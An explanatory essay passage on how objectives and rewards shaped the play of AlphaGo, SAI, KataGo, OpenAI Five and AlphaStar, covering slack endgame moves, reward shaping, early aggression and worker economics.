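Several other accounts support SiliconANGLE's report that AlphaGo was well ahead for most of its first game against Ke. The American Go E-Journal reported that Redmond's analysis had AlphaGo ahead from fairly early on, and Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, said Ke never seemed to have a real chance. In *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, Uberdude, a strong British amateur, wrote that AlphaGo had led by more than half a point and then "played a soft/safe endgame". Another contributor followed a separate Go program, DeepZenGo, whose estimates of AlphaGo's chance of winning favored it from the start, passed 80% mid-game and neared 100% by the end.

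In the last moves of a game, a half-point lead can mean an estimated win probability near 100% because almost nothing remains uncertain. For most of the game, AlphaGo seems to have let Ke have what he wanted in one part of the board after another. Uberdude pointed to several such exchanges and thought AlphaGo accepted them because the result was still good enough to win. At least one choice looked so strange that Ke said it would never happen in a game between humans.

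The objective that produced quiet play in the first game led AlphaGo into a fierce fight in the second, which helps to show that it was not simply a cautious player. Hassabis said afterwards that, by AlphaGo's own estimate, the second game was even for the first 50 moves and very close for the next 50. DeepZenGo at one point put Ke's chance of winning as high as 60%. AlphaGo had no lead to protect, so it joined a complicated fight between several weak groups and won when Ke resigned.

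Quiet play is safe only if the program is right about being ahead. *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (American Go E-Journal, 2017) quotes Redmond on a game between two later versions of AlphaGo. He had the impression that one of them, Master, rated its position as winning and was "closing up shop". He wondered whether it had misread a sequence of about 60 moves that decided whether a group would live, in which case it may have been protecting a lead it did not have.

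### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

Lee's only win of the 2016 match began with a misjudgment of this kind. He took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence and then invaded it late. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond had seen Lee try this strategy since the second game. Move 78 was a surprising play by Lee in the center that many people called brilliant. After studying it, Redmond became convinced that it should not have worked against the correct replies.

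AlphaGo did not find them. The Verge's *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* reports that Hassabis placed the mistake at move 79 and said that AlphaGo's estimate did not reflect it until about move 87. AlphaGo overestimated its chances because it misjudged Lee's move, according to WFDD's *After three losses, master Go player scores win against computer*. So for about eight moves, it was choosing as if it were still ahead.

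This could happen because of how AlphaGo allocates its search. If the policy network gives a dangerous move a very low probability, AlphaGo runs few simulations of it, and the search may not go deep enough to reveal the danger. This may not have been the cause, however, and DeepMind's team was still trying to understand the mistake when Garlock spoke to Redmond the next day.

Once its estimated chance of winning had fallen, AlphaGo played moves that puzzled experts. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161 as threats that an opponent could easily answer. Each either lost points or used up an opportunity that might have been valuable later. AlphaGo never recovered, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that Lee won after 180 moves.

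Taking risks makes sense for a player who is behind. If a player trails by 10 points and the steepness is 0.2, they have a 12% chance of winning. A move that loses another 2 points but makes the position much more complicated, lowering the steepness to 0.1, raises that chance to 23%. A program that played only for points would not make this move and would lose by a smaller margin.

But moves 87 and 161 did not make the game harder for Lee, because the correct answers were easy to find. Kierulf blames the way the search averages its results. Suppose a quiet move gives AlphaGo an 8% chance of winning, while a threat gives it 5% if the opponent answers and 95% if the opponent plays elsewhere. If the opponent ignores the threat in one simulation out of ten, the threat averages 14% and looks better than the quiet move. The threat's true value is 5% against a professional who will certainly answer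 it.

The same error does less harm when a program is ahead. Suppose a quiet move gives a 90% chance of winning, while the threat gives 88% if the opponent answers it and 99% if the opponent ignores it. If the opponent ignores it 10% of the time in the search, the threat averages 89.1%. The search picks the quiet move because the program has little left to gain from the opponent's mistake.

Kierulf, who did not work on AlphaGo, offered this as his own explanation. Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University whom 9to5Google quoted after the game, suggested something similar. He wrote that when all reasonable moves have a low chance of winning, this pushes AlphaGo towards moves that work unless the opponent finds the one correct reply. With more simulations, the search should try that reply more often, and the threat's average should fall towards its true value. The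 problem comes from limited search and a poor picture of how the opponent will respond, rather than from the decision to take risks.

The flat part of the curve, which explains a winning program's slack moves, probably mattered less in this game. The version that Silver and colleagues describe resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10%. At 10%, one point still changes the estimate more than a third as much as it does in an even game. A winning program keeps playing, so its estimate can easily reach 99.9%, where one point changes it only about 1/250 as much as in an even game. If the version that played Lee used the same resignation rule, it never played on in positions where all moves seemed equally hopeless.

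AlphaGo sometimes played well from behind. Silver and colleagues tested it against three other Go programs, giving each opponent four extra stones at the start, a large advantage. AlphaGo won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. It had a whole game to outplay these weaker opponents, and even a large deficit at the start of a game leaves a real chance of winning. Against Lee, it faced a much stronger opponent and had far fewer moves left to catch up.

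### Programs that also play for points

An older way to get sensible moves from a losing program is to change the komi in its calculations. If the program is 8 points behind, it can add 8 points to its own score and search for the best move as if the game were even. It may still be losing, but it stops wasting moves on hopeless threats and can take advantage if the opponent makes a mistake. Kierulf used this method in SmartGo. He doubted that it would work for AlphaGo, because the value network had learned to predict the winner, not the margin. Silver and colleagues had trained it only for a komi of 7.5.

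SAI removes this limit. Its neural network estimates both the expected lead and the steepness for each position, and the logistic formula then gives the win probability for any komi. The training games were still scored only as wins or losses. Since one result at one komi gives little information about the size of a lead, Morandin and colleagues started some games from the middle of others and changed the komi so that the position was roughly even. This gave the network examples of many different leads in games that either side could still win. They used about one such game for every two complete ones.

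When SAI plays for points, it chooses an imaginary penalty that moves its win probability back towards 50%. A setting called λ controls how far the probability moves. SAI plays only to win when λ = 0, while at λ = 1 it treats every position as even and tries to take every point it can.

An example with λ = 0.5 shows why this reduces slack moves. If SAI leads by 2.5 points and the steepness is 5, its real win probability is almost 100%. SAI then imposes an imaginary penalty of nearly 2.3 points, which lowers the figure halfway to 50%, to about 75%. A move that loses one point now lowers it from 75% to about 2%, a drop large enough for the search to detect easily. The full version of SAI averages over a range of penalties rather than using one.

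Morandin and colleagues trained SAI on a 9 by 9 board. Human reviewers found that it made fewer slack moves than Leela Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. This supports the indifference explanation, since the program whose objective took points into account gave fewer of them away. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change came from the objective.

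SAI can also win when it has to give its opponent extra points. In the 2020 version of their paper, Morandin and colleagues matched three strong SAI networks against weaker ones from earlier in training. Against the two weakest, the strong networks won on average more than 70% of their games as White and more than 29% as Black, even with a penalty of up to six points. Against opponents of about their own strength, they won less than 2% as Black with a four-point penalty. A deficit that nearly decides a game between equals can therefore be small compared with the points a weaker player loses through mistakes. SAI also beat a human of professional strength after giving up six extra points, although one win is little evidence of how reliably it could do so.

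KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, adds the score to the objective. Morandin and colleagues describe it as maximizing a weighted sum of the win probability and the expected value of a nonlinear function of the score.

Even a small weight on the score can prevent slack moves without making a program greedy. Suppose, as a simpler illustration than KataGo's own formula, that the program values each point as much as one percentage point of win probability. Near the end of a game with a steepness of 5, keeping a lead of 2.5 points instead of 1.5 raises the win probability by only 0.05 percentage points, but the extra point is itself worth another percentage point, so the program keeps it. In the earlier example of the dangerous fight, the safe move gives up 2 points of score but gains 8 percentage points of win probability, so the program still plays safe.

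A nonlinear function can also make each extra point count for less once the lead is large, so the program does not take big risks to extend a comfortable lead. In a handicap game, where the estimated chance of winning may begin near zero, the program can use the score to tell good moves from bad ones until its chances improve.

Go programs no longer all have the same objective. Leela Zero followed AlphaGo Zero in counting only wins. KataGo, which many players now use to analyze their games, shows an expected score as well as a win probability. The score is more useful than the win probability for learning from a finished game. A contributor to the discussion that Spight began pointed out that a perfect player would rate every move at either 0% or 100%, while a score would still show how many points each mistake lost.

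## OpenAI Five and the value of early attacks

In Dota 2, unlike Go, a team can spend its lead on better equipment during the game, so a small advantage in the first ten minutes can grow. OpenAI Five became known for attacking early and in groups, and for winning in about half the usual time. Mein-MMO's *The champions of DOTA 2 have no chance against the AI* credited it with a "snowball tactic". The term fits an early version of the agent fairly well, but the version that beat the world champions played more patiently and could also win long games.

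### From one kill to a larger lead

Three lanes connect the two bases in Dota 2, and each team has towers along every lane that shoot at approaching enemies. Suppose two heroes ambush and kill an enemy hero in a lane five minutes into the game. They gain gold and experience, while the dead hero earns nothing until it returns. With nobody defending the lane, the attackers can damage its tower, and destroying it brings more gold. The tower never comes back, so they can go further up the lane and collect gold in areas that used to be dangerous. They spend the gold on items that help them win the next fight.

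Kills matter mainly for the advantages they bring, such as gold. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) explains that gold is often a better guide to who is winning than the number of kills, because it determines how quickly a team can buy upgrades. Teams also earn gold by destroying buildings and killing neutral monsters.

A single early kill gives a team a small edge. Suppose each team's gold and items are worth 10,000 gold and a kill adds 300 to one side, making it 3% richer. On the Dota 2 curve Huang and colleagues fitted, that would raise the team's chance of winning a fight from 50% to roughly 54%. Three such kills would raise it to about 63%. If each team were already worth 60,000, an extra 300 would add less than one percentage point. This is one reason to attack early, although later kills usually bring more gold and keep the victim out of play for longer.

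This sequence can fail at any step. The other defenders may arrive in time to save the tower, or the attackers may waste the opening by chasing someone. A dead hero can also pay gold to return at once (a "buyback"). Heroes preparing an ambush are not collecting gold from creeps, so a team whose attacks keep failing falls behind.

OpenAI (2018) described how OpenAI Five benefited from its attacks in June 2018, when it was beating amateur teams. It ambushed players who had advanced too far, then grouped its heroes to take towers before the other team could organize a response. It repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane, which forced the fighting into an area the enemy found harder to defend. It also gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, who usually leave most of it to their teammates. This let the team reach its peak damage sooner and use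 an advantage before the enemy caught up.

### How the style changed

Berner and colleagues report that early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. If it gained an early advantage, it won in under 20 minutes. If the enemy avoided those fights and collected gold, OpenAI Five fell far behind, could not recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on group fights and pressed hard when well ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. They also began to concentrate gold on their strongest heroes, as human teams do.

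This account summarizes comments from human players, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's style is hard to analyze rigorously. Their record of matches against strong teams allows a rough check of the account. An asterisk marks a game the human team surrendered.

| Date | Opponents | Length of wins | Length of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals; Team Secret; paiN Gaming; Chinese professionals | 17:00\*, 21:38\*, 24:56\* | 35:47, 38:55, 45:44, 48:46, 52:29 |
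| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 31:33, 48:16, 48:57 | None |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 24:29\*, 25:08\*, 25:30\*, 27:36\* | None |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 17:11, 28:16, 31:33 | None |
| April 2019 | OG | 20:51, 38:18 | None |

In August 2018, each of OpenAI Five's three wins was shorter than each of its five losses. If game length were unrelated to who won, this would happen only one time in 56.

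Surrenders explain part of this difference. Human teams could surrender but OpenAI Five never did, so only its wins could end early. Even with ten more minutes each, all three wins would still have been shorter than the shortest loss.

The choice of heroes is a more serious problem for the comparison. Three of the eight games were played at OpenAI's Benchmark event, against the team of commentators and former professionals. According to OpenAI (2018), the agent estimated its chance of winning at 95% before the first game and 76.2% before the second, and it won both. Before the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the agent, which estimated its chance at 2.9% and lost. The heroes, rather than how the agent used a lead, may explain why these games were short or long. Without these three games, one short win and four long losses remain, and the win would be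 the shortest of the five by chance one time in five.

The two losses at The International, the game's world championship, also don't fully fit the account. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the agent kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. PC Gamer noted that it roughly matched its opponents in kills but rarely in gold, and fell behind when it had to move around the map and take objectives. The agent seems to have failed to turn a promising position into a win, rather than collapsing early. But if OpenAI relied on the agent's own estimates of its chances, the position may never have been so good, because the agent calculates them as if the opponent will play the rest of the game like OpenAI Five, and these opponents were better at the late game.

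By October, the agent could win long games. Two of its three wins over Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes. But most of its wins were still quick. Nine of its twelve wins from October onwards took less than 32 minutes, and the median was about 28 minutes. Berner and colleagues say a typical game takes 45 minutes.

The long wins do not prove that the agent had learned to recover from a deficit, because it may have led Team Lithium throughout and taken a long time to finish. The record may also contain copying errors, since it lists 31:33 as the length of three different games, including one against an audience team in June 2018, and 20:51 as the length of two.

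Until mid-August 2018, every hero in OpenAI Five's matches had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. In the normal game, each team shared a single courier that the enemy could kill. According to OpenAI's report on The International, the extra couriers led the agent to develop its high-pressure style. They kept delivering healing items, so wounded heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

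OpenAI removed the extra couriers before The International and trained the agent with a single one for only six days. OpenAI did not think the change caused the two losses there, and the other three August losses came before the change. However, all the long wins came after it. The agent may have played more patiently partly because the new rules made constant attacks harder to sustain.

### What training rewarded

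Berner and colleagues think the intermediate rewards probably influenced the agent's style. They chose these rewards at the start of the project, based on what people who knew the game considered useful. The rewards shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play. After T minutes, an intermediate reward was multiplied by 0.6^(T/10), which left 36% of its full value at minute 20 and 13% at minute 40.

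| Event | Full reward | At minute 20 | At minute 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting 100 gold | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6.00 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Dying | −1.00 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Winning the game | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Every hero on the team received the rewards for towers, barracks and winning. The rewards for gold and death went only to the hero who gained the gold or died, although a separate rule could share them among teammates.

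The reward for killing an enemy hero was −0.6. This did not discourage kills, because the killer also received rewards for the gold and experience. A kill worth 300 gold earned 1.8 for the gold alone at full value. Berner and colleagues subtracted 0.6 because they thought the total would otherwise be too high.

Subtracting the enemy team's average reward gave the agent another reason to attack. If the two teams collected gold peacefully at the same rate, their rewards cancelled out. If a hero's attack kept an enemy from collecting 100 gold, each of the five teammates gained 0.12 in reward, for a total of 0.6, as much as the team would have gained by collecting 100 gold itself. OpenAI explained in a June 2018 post that it subtracted the enemy's average to stop the agents from finding situations in which both sides could profit.

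The time weighting was meant to keep training from neglecting the opening in favor of the late game, where gains were much larger. It was not meant to encourage early attacks.

For gold, the weighting largely corrects this imbalance. If a team's income grows by two-thirds every ten minutes, its weighted reward from gold stays constant. But a tower can fall only once, and its reward before weighting does not grow over time. An outer tower was worth 1.35 to each hero at minute 10 and 0.81 at minute 20. The agent therefore gained by taking a tower early, even if it was certain to take it later. A preference for early attacks on buildings may have been a side effect of a rule meant to help the agent learn openings.

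Late in the game, the reward weighting favored winning over collecting gold. At minute 40, a hero needed about 6,400 gold to match the reward for a win, up from about 830 at the start. This reduced the risk that the agent would keep gathering gold when it could finish the game.

Like many reinforcement learning agents, OpenAI Five discounted future rewards. In June 2018, a reward lost half its value for every five minutes of delay, so winning five minutes sooner was worth twice as much. Because the opposing team's reward was subtracted from the agent's own, a defeat carried a penalty of 5 units, and postponing it by five minutes halved that penalty. Discounting may therefore have contributed to the pattern of quick wins and drawn-out losses.

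By the end of training, a five-minute delay reduced a reward's value by only about 30%. This gave the agent less incentive to favor quick rewards, which fits its more patient style. But it had also trained for much longer under different rules, so discounting alone cannot explain the change in style.

### Learning to look further ahead

OpenAI's explanations of the early style do not quite agree. In June 2018, it cited the agent's grouping up to attack towers as evidence of long-term planning, because this takes time that heroes could spend collecting gold. Berner and colleagues later described a stage when all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought anyone who approached. They considered this a trap because it brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, as the team lost the resources in the other lanes.

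Both explanations may be right. Grouping to take a tower and then separating can be worth the lost income, while staying together all game gives up too much. To discourage constant grouping, Berner and colleagues assigned heroes to random lanes in training games and penalized them for leaving. A later test showed little benefit from this, so the agent might have learned to spread out anyway.

A more direct experiment tested whether planning further ahead made the agent stronger. Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead the agent looked by its horizon, the delay at which a reward keeps about 37% of its value. They took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more of their games against the original, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), but the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

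This suggests that the agent could learn from consequences several minutes away, which it would need to do to skip a fight now and win a better one later. But the experiment measured only how often the agents won, not whether they attacked less when they were behind.

Berner and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme, a run rewarded only for winning and losing, with a horizon of one hour so that the final result could influence decisions throughout a game. The agent's openings still seemed weaker, but it had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. Actions near the end are easier to connect with the result than an early kill, which may help to win the game but comes thousands of decisions before it ends.

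OpenAI had found a similar difficulty in one-on-one Dota 2, where an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly than usual. It reached a rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, while OpenAI's best one-on-one agent reached 90.

These experiments suggest that intermediate rewards helped OpenAI Five develop its strong openings, but they do not show that it could never have learned them without those rewards. The win-only run in the full game was small, and the judgement about its openings came from watching games rather than measurement.

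The intermediate rewards were a useful guide to winning, but Berner and colleagues also found a change that raised the win rate without raising the reward. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 of its learned numbers to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. The researchers think this is why training had not found the improvement.

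### The first game against OG

By its own estimate, OpenAI Five first gained an advantage over OG when the teams chose heroes. Berner and colleagues had not trained it to choose them, so they used its win-predicting network to estimate its chance of winning at the start of a game for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of five-hero teams. At each turn, a program picked the hero that would give OpenAI Five the best chance if OG made the strongest possible replies.

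OG's first pick, Earthshaker, raised the estimate from 52.8% to 65.1%, according to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019). The broadcast gave 64.3% instead of 65.1%, and its figure rose to 67.6% by the end of the selection.

Choosing Earthshaker may have been a smaller mistake for OG than the network's prediction suggests. The hero can create a long wall of rock that blocks movement, and Berner and colleagues found that their agent had trouble with the wall's geometry, so Earthshaker did badly in training games. The network's prediction was based on how well OpenAI Five would play the hero, and OG's players may have been much better with it, so part of the apparent edge could have come from the agent's weakness.

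WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose heroes to exploit what it saw as the agent's vulnerability to early ambushes and unpredictable play. This seemed to work at first. About five minutes into the game, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped.

Player.One reports early losses in the top lane, where OpenAI Five had sent Gyrocopter and Sven. The agent sent another hero, Crystal Maiden, to help. It also began paying to bring dead heroes back immediately, and Player.One credits these buybacks with turning the game around. Human players usually save their gold at that stage. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that people in test games had laughed at the buybacks and then lost.

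Buying back a dead hero early could make sense if it stops the enemy from taking a tower after the kill. The buyback costs the team gold, but the returning hero can defend the lane and keep earning. Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who wrote about the match, was unsure whether the agent had discovered something useful or was playing strangely. Its wins do not settle the question, because a much stronger team can win despite a bad habit.

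*A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers* (Vazquez, 2019) described the game as back-and-forth for most of its length. About 18 minutes in, OG killed Sven and destroyed the outer tower in the top lane. The Game Haus described the human team as dominant at this point, and OG's players asked for the agent's latest estimate.

Less than a minute later, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered all five of its own in the middle lane and announced that its chance of winning was above 95%. This confused spectators, who had seen an even game. But the agent could now attack OG's base while only two heroes were alive to defend it, and within two minutes it had destroyed two towers and both barracks in the middle lane. Losing a barracks makes the enemy's creeps in that lane stronger for the rest of the game, so a few seconds of fighting had given OpenAI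 Five a lasting advantage.

OpenAI Five took another 20 minutes to win, finishing at 38:18. One win is not enough to tell whether the 95% estimate was accurate. Berner and colleagues later gave the recorded game to Rerun, a second agent they had trained separately with the same method. As Rerun's training progressed, its estimates approached those of OpenAI Five, so the estimates were unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. However, both agents had learned only from self-play, so they could have made the same mistakes about human opponents.

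In this game, OpenAI Five's attacks could bring down a tower even when heroes had left it. Berner and colleagues also trained small networks to predict whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular building. The predictions for Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden rose when they attacked a tower in the bottom lane and fell when OG's heroes chased them off, but OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower about half a minute later. In the middle lane, all five of the agent's heroes attacked a tower. When a few of OG's heroes came to defend it, most of the attackers chased them away, but the tower still fell.

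OpenAI Five divided its gold more evenly than OG did. The Game Haus found that by the end, OpenAI Five's richest hero was worth just over 7,000 gold more than its poorest, while the difference for OG was more than 18,000. Human players often leave a kill to the hero who can make the best use of the gold, but OpenAI Five's heroes took whichever kill was available. Berner and colleagues write that the later agent concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, but it may have done so more than before and still less than OG. Winning more fights would also have spread gold more evenly among its heroes.

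OpenAI Five won the second game in 20:51, about half the average time. This was closer to the quick wins it was known for than the first game, which was long and included an early setback. However, OG was no longer clearly the strongest team in the world. Irpan noted that one ranking placed it about eleventh at the time.

### Reaction time and coordination

OpenAI concluded that OpenAI Five's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes, although a program might win early fights just by reacting faster than people. The agent's average reaction time was 80 milliseconds in June 2018. OpenAI increased it to 200 milliseconds before the Benchmark and saw no evidence of a change in how the agent played.

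OpenAI Five's reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds against OG. Human visual reaction time is about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests, and Berner and colleagues think it is probably longer in a real Dota 2 game, so the agent was still somewhat faster than its opponents. It also received every visible unit's position and health at each step, while a human has to move the camera and click to find some of that information. Irpan thought the agent played against OG like a person with very good control, and that its reactions were more believable than before.

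OpenAI (2019) attributed the agent's improvement between its losses at The International and its wins over OG to eight times as much training computation. Reaction time cannot explain the improvement, because it stayed about the same. PC Gamer reported that the August 2018 version already responded faster than humans in fights, including when invisible enemies suddenly appeared, yet it lost both games. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although OpenAI warned that these games used the newer rules, which the older version had never practiced.

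Fast and precise control may still have been necessary for OpenAI Five's success. Berner and colleagues describe an agent that judged precisely when a badly wounded hero could risk attacking. The Game Haus gives an example from the OG match, in which Crystal Maiden was surrounded with less than 10% of her health left. She used her most powerful ability instead of trying to escape, the rest of her team arrived, and OpenAI Five killed three heroes and lost one. The decision required an accurate estimate of the damage, but it also depended on teammates being close enough to help.

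The agent's design made this kind of coordination easier. Copies of the same network controlled all five heroes and received almost the same information. The copies sent each other no messages, but each had learned by playing alongside others that responded as it did. A human player has to guess what four different teammates will do or wait for them to say.

Training also made the heroes share their rewards. A setting called team spirit, written τ, determined each hero's reward:

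reward = (1 − τ) × the hero's own reward + τ × the team's average reward

At τ = 0, a hero was rewarded only for its own actions, while at τ = 1 all five heroes shared the reward for a kill equally, whoever made it. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, because individual rewards helped heroes learn basic skills faster at the start. Full sharing would explain why OpenAI Five's heroes did not leave kills for a particular teammate. It would also make a hero's death worthwhile if the rest of the team gained enough. The professional commentator Blitz, who played against the agent at the Benchmark, had earlier compared it to "five selfless players".

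The evidence suggests that coordination was a larger advantage than speed, but OpenAI's test does not show how much speed contributed. It compared reaction times of 80 and 200 milliseconds, both faster than a typical human's. A stronger test would be to slow the final agent's reactions to 300 or 400 milliseconds, train it at that speed, and check whether it still won its early fights.

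## AlphaStar, economic growth and unit control

A StarCraft II player who buys workers early will have more money later but fewer soldiers in the meantime. In its first matches against professionals, AlphaStar built more workers than most players thought useful. It also controlled its soldiers with a precision that looked inhuman to many viewers. Observers disagreed about whether the extra workers or the precise control won its games.

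### What a worker earns

A probe, the worker of the Protoss race, costs 50 minerals, the game's main resource, according to the player guide *SC2 Protoss analysis the probe*. A normal base has eight mineral patches. In *Scientifically measuring mining speed*, PiousFlea (2010) found that 16 workers on eight patches gather about 672 minerals a minute, or 42 each.

The game's clock at the time counted seconds at Normal speed, but players compete at Faster, which is 1.4 times as fast according to Liquipedia's *Game Speed*. A worker therefore gathers about 59 minerals in a real minute and earns back its price after 51 seconds of mining. Altered Gamer's *Starcraft 2 Probe Guide* gives a build time of 17 seconds on the old clock, or about 12 real seconds, so a worker has paid for itself roughly 63 seconds after the player orders it.

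Players measured these rates in the game's first year, but AlphaStar played versions from 2018 and 2019. The rates probably still held. A contributor to the official forum thread *When did they change mining?* wrote that a later expansion changed how quickly minerals run out but not how many workers a base needs.

Each player starts with 12 workers, which bring in about 706 minerals a minute. A base builds one worker at a time, so building them continuously costs only about 247 minerals a minute. A player can afford this from the start, so build time limits how fast the economy grows, and income from a single base rises linearly. Income compounds only when the player spends some of it on a second base, which builds workers alongside the first and has its own minerals.

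Adding workers to a base also brings diminishing returns, because only one can mine a patch at a time. Two can share a patch easily, since one mines while the other carries minerals home, but a third spends much of its time waiting or looking for a free patch. PiousFlea measured about 816 minerals a minute on the old clock for a completely full base, of which the last eight workers together add only 144.

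| Workers on one base | Minerals per real minute | Added by each of the latest workers | Mining time to repay 50 minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 706 | 59 | 51 seconds |
| 16 | 941 | 59 | 51 seconds |
| 24 | 1,142 | 25 | 2 minutes |
| More than 24 | 1,142 | 0 | Never |

Returns fall again when patches run out. The *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes*, which describe changes that the game's developer, Blizzard, was testing in 2026, list the earlier sizes as 1,800 minerals for a large patch and 900 for a small one. Half of a base's patches were small, and two workers on each would exhaust them in less than eight minutes. The base then yielded at most 571 minerals a minute, however many workers it had. Since AlphaStar's games lasted about ten minutes, the income of a player who never expanded could fall by about 40% before the end.

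### Investing and surviving an early attack

A player who invests in more workers is weaker for a while. Suppose two Protoss players start with 12 workers each and put every mineral they don't spend on workers into soldiers. One stops at 12 workers, while the other builds four more. The second player's army falls behind by up to 164 minerals' worth of soldiers, catches up after about 80 seconds, and then gains 235 minerals' worth a minute on the first player's.

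Going from 16 workers to 24 is a slower investment. After two and a quarter minutes, a player who does this is almost 300 minerals behind one who stops at 16, and only catches up after about 3 minutes 40 seconds. A Zealot, a basic Protoss soldier, costs 100 minerals, so the player with more workers would have an army nearly three Zealots smaller if attacked shortly after the two-minute mark, but between two and three Zealots larger if attacked at five minutes. Real games develop more slowly because players must construct buildings before they can make soldiers, but the player who builds more workers still falls behind first and pulls ahead later.

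A few missing soldiers can matter a great deal. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, everyone can shoot at once, so each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If A and B are the sizes of the two armies, and a and b measure how effective each soldier is, then

a·A² − b·B²

stays constant during the fight. When 13 soldiers meet 10 of equal quality, the larger army wins with about √(13² − 10²) ≈ 8 left. It has killed ten and lost five, and nobody is left to defend the enemy's workers.

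An attacker can also bypass the enemy army and raid the economy, which players call harassment. Blizzard's guide to the game recommends attacking workers mining minerals, because they are numerous and exposed. Even workers that escape stop gathering while they run.

### Why AlphaStar built so many workers

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, five against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. TLO normally played Zerg but used Protoss for these games. Early in training, the agents favored risky surprise attacks. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that announced the results, lists "over-extending a base with more workers" among the strategies that emerged later.

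Irpan (2019) wrote that AlphaStar seemed never to stop building workers, even when this delayed its second base. Other players had massed workers before, but they often stopped before a base was full because the returns fell. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* listed crowding mineral lines with workers among several decisions that professionals would consider questionable. Another was building so many Disruptors, which have an explosive attack, that AlphaStar damaged its own army.

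Irpan suggested that spare workers protect a player against harassment. Going by the mining rates, a raid that kills 6 of 16 workers cuts income from 941 to 588 minerals a minute, and a single base needs 73 seconds to replace them. A player with 22 workers would still have 16 after the same raid and earn 941. The six spares cost 300 minerals, but each mines enough to cover its cost in about two minutes, so they cost little in the long run even if no raid comes.

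Spare workers can also move to a new base. If a player with 24 workers on one base opens a second and sends eight of them there, all 24 mine at the full rate and income rises from 1,142 to 1,411 minerals a minute. A player with 16 workers gains nothing from the second base until it has more workers, and reaching 24 takes about 49 seconds even when both bases are building them. However, AlphaStar expanded later in order to build its extra workers, which cancels some of this advantage. If the delay was longer than 49 seconds, it may have cancelled all of it.

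Long before AlphaStar, contributors to *SC2 Optimal worker saturation* advised building more workers than the efficient number, because a player will probably lose some to harassment and need others to construct buildings. One contributor thought going past 24 was foolish unless a new base was nearly ready. Another warned that the game caps the total number of units, so each worker takes a place that a soldier could fill. AlphaStar may therefore have taken a familiar idea further than people usually did, rather than discovered a new one.

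The reasons for AlphaStar's behavior are conjecture, although the mining rates have been measured. DeepMind's post mentions only economic strength. Neither DeepMind nor the commentators describe a direct test, which would compare agents trained with and without a cap on workers. AlphaStar's ten wins don't settle the question either, because it could have won despite wasting some resources on workers.

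Even if the extra workers helped AlphaStar, they may not help a person. A contributor to *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24* argued that people could easily copy the extra workers, since building them takes little speed, but that they were part of a complete strategy suited to AlphaStar's abilities. An agent with excellent control of its soldiers can defend itself with fewer of them and spend what it saves on its economy. The same contributor suggested checking whether agents with different speed limits all built extra workers. Vinyals and colleagues later trained agents under different limits, but they compared the agents' ratings rather than their economies, and the chart of units built leaves out workers.

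### Imitation, reinforcement learning and the league

AlphaStar began by imitating people. For the version published in October 2019, Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the online rankings. The network learned to predict each action the human player took. It also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, which helped it distinguish many different openings. Imitation alone produced an agent rated above 84% of human players.

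Reinforcement learning then adjusted the network to win more often. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar received no reward for collecting money, and its training did not discount later results. A worker was valuable only if it helped win the game, so training did not directly favor a large economy or a quick victory.

With so little feedback, an agent has trouble finding a new strategy by accident. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries flying units, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units before it learns to use the flying ones. The researchers used human games to counter this. In some training games, the agent earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human player. Throughout training,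 it was also penalized whenever its choices diverged from the imitation agent's.

Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once in the league for 44 days, regularly saving frozen copies as new opponents, and ended with almost 900. They gave the agents three roles.

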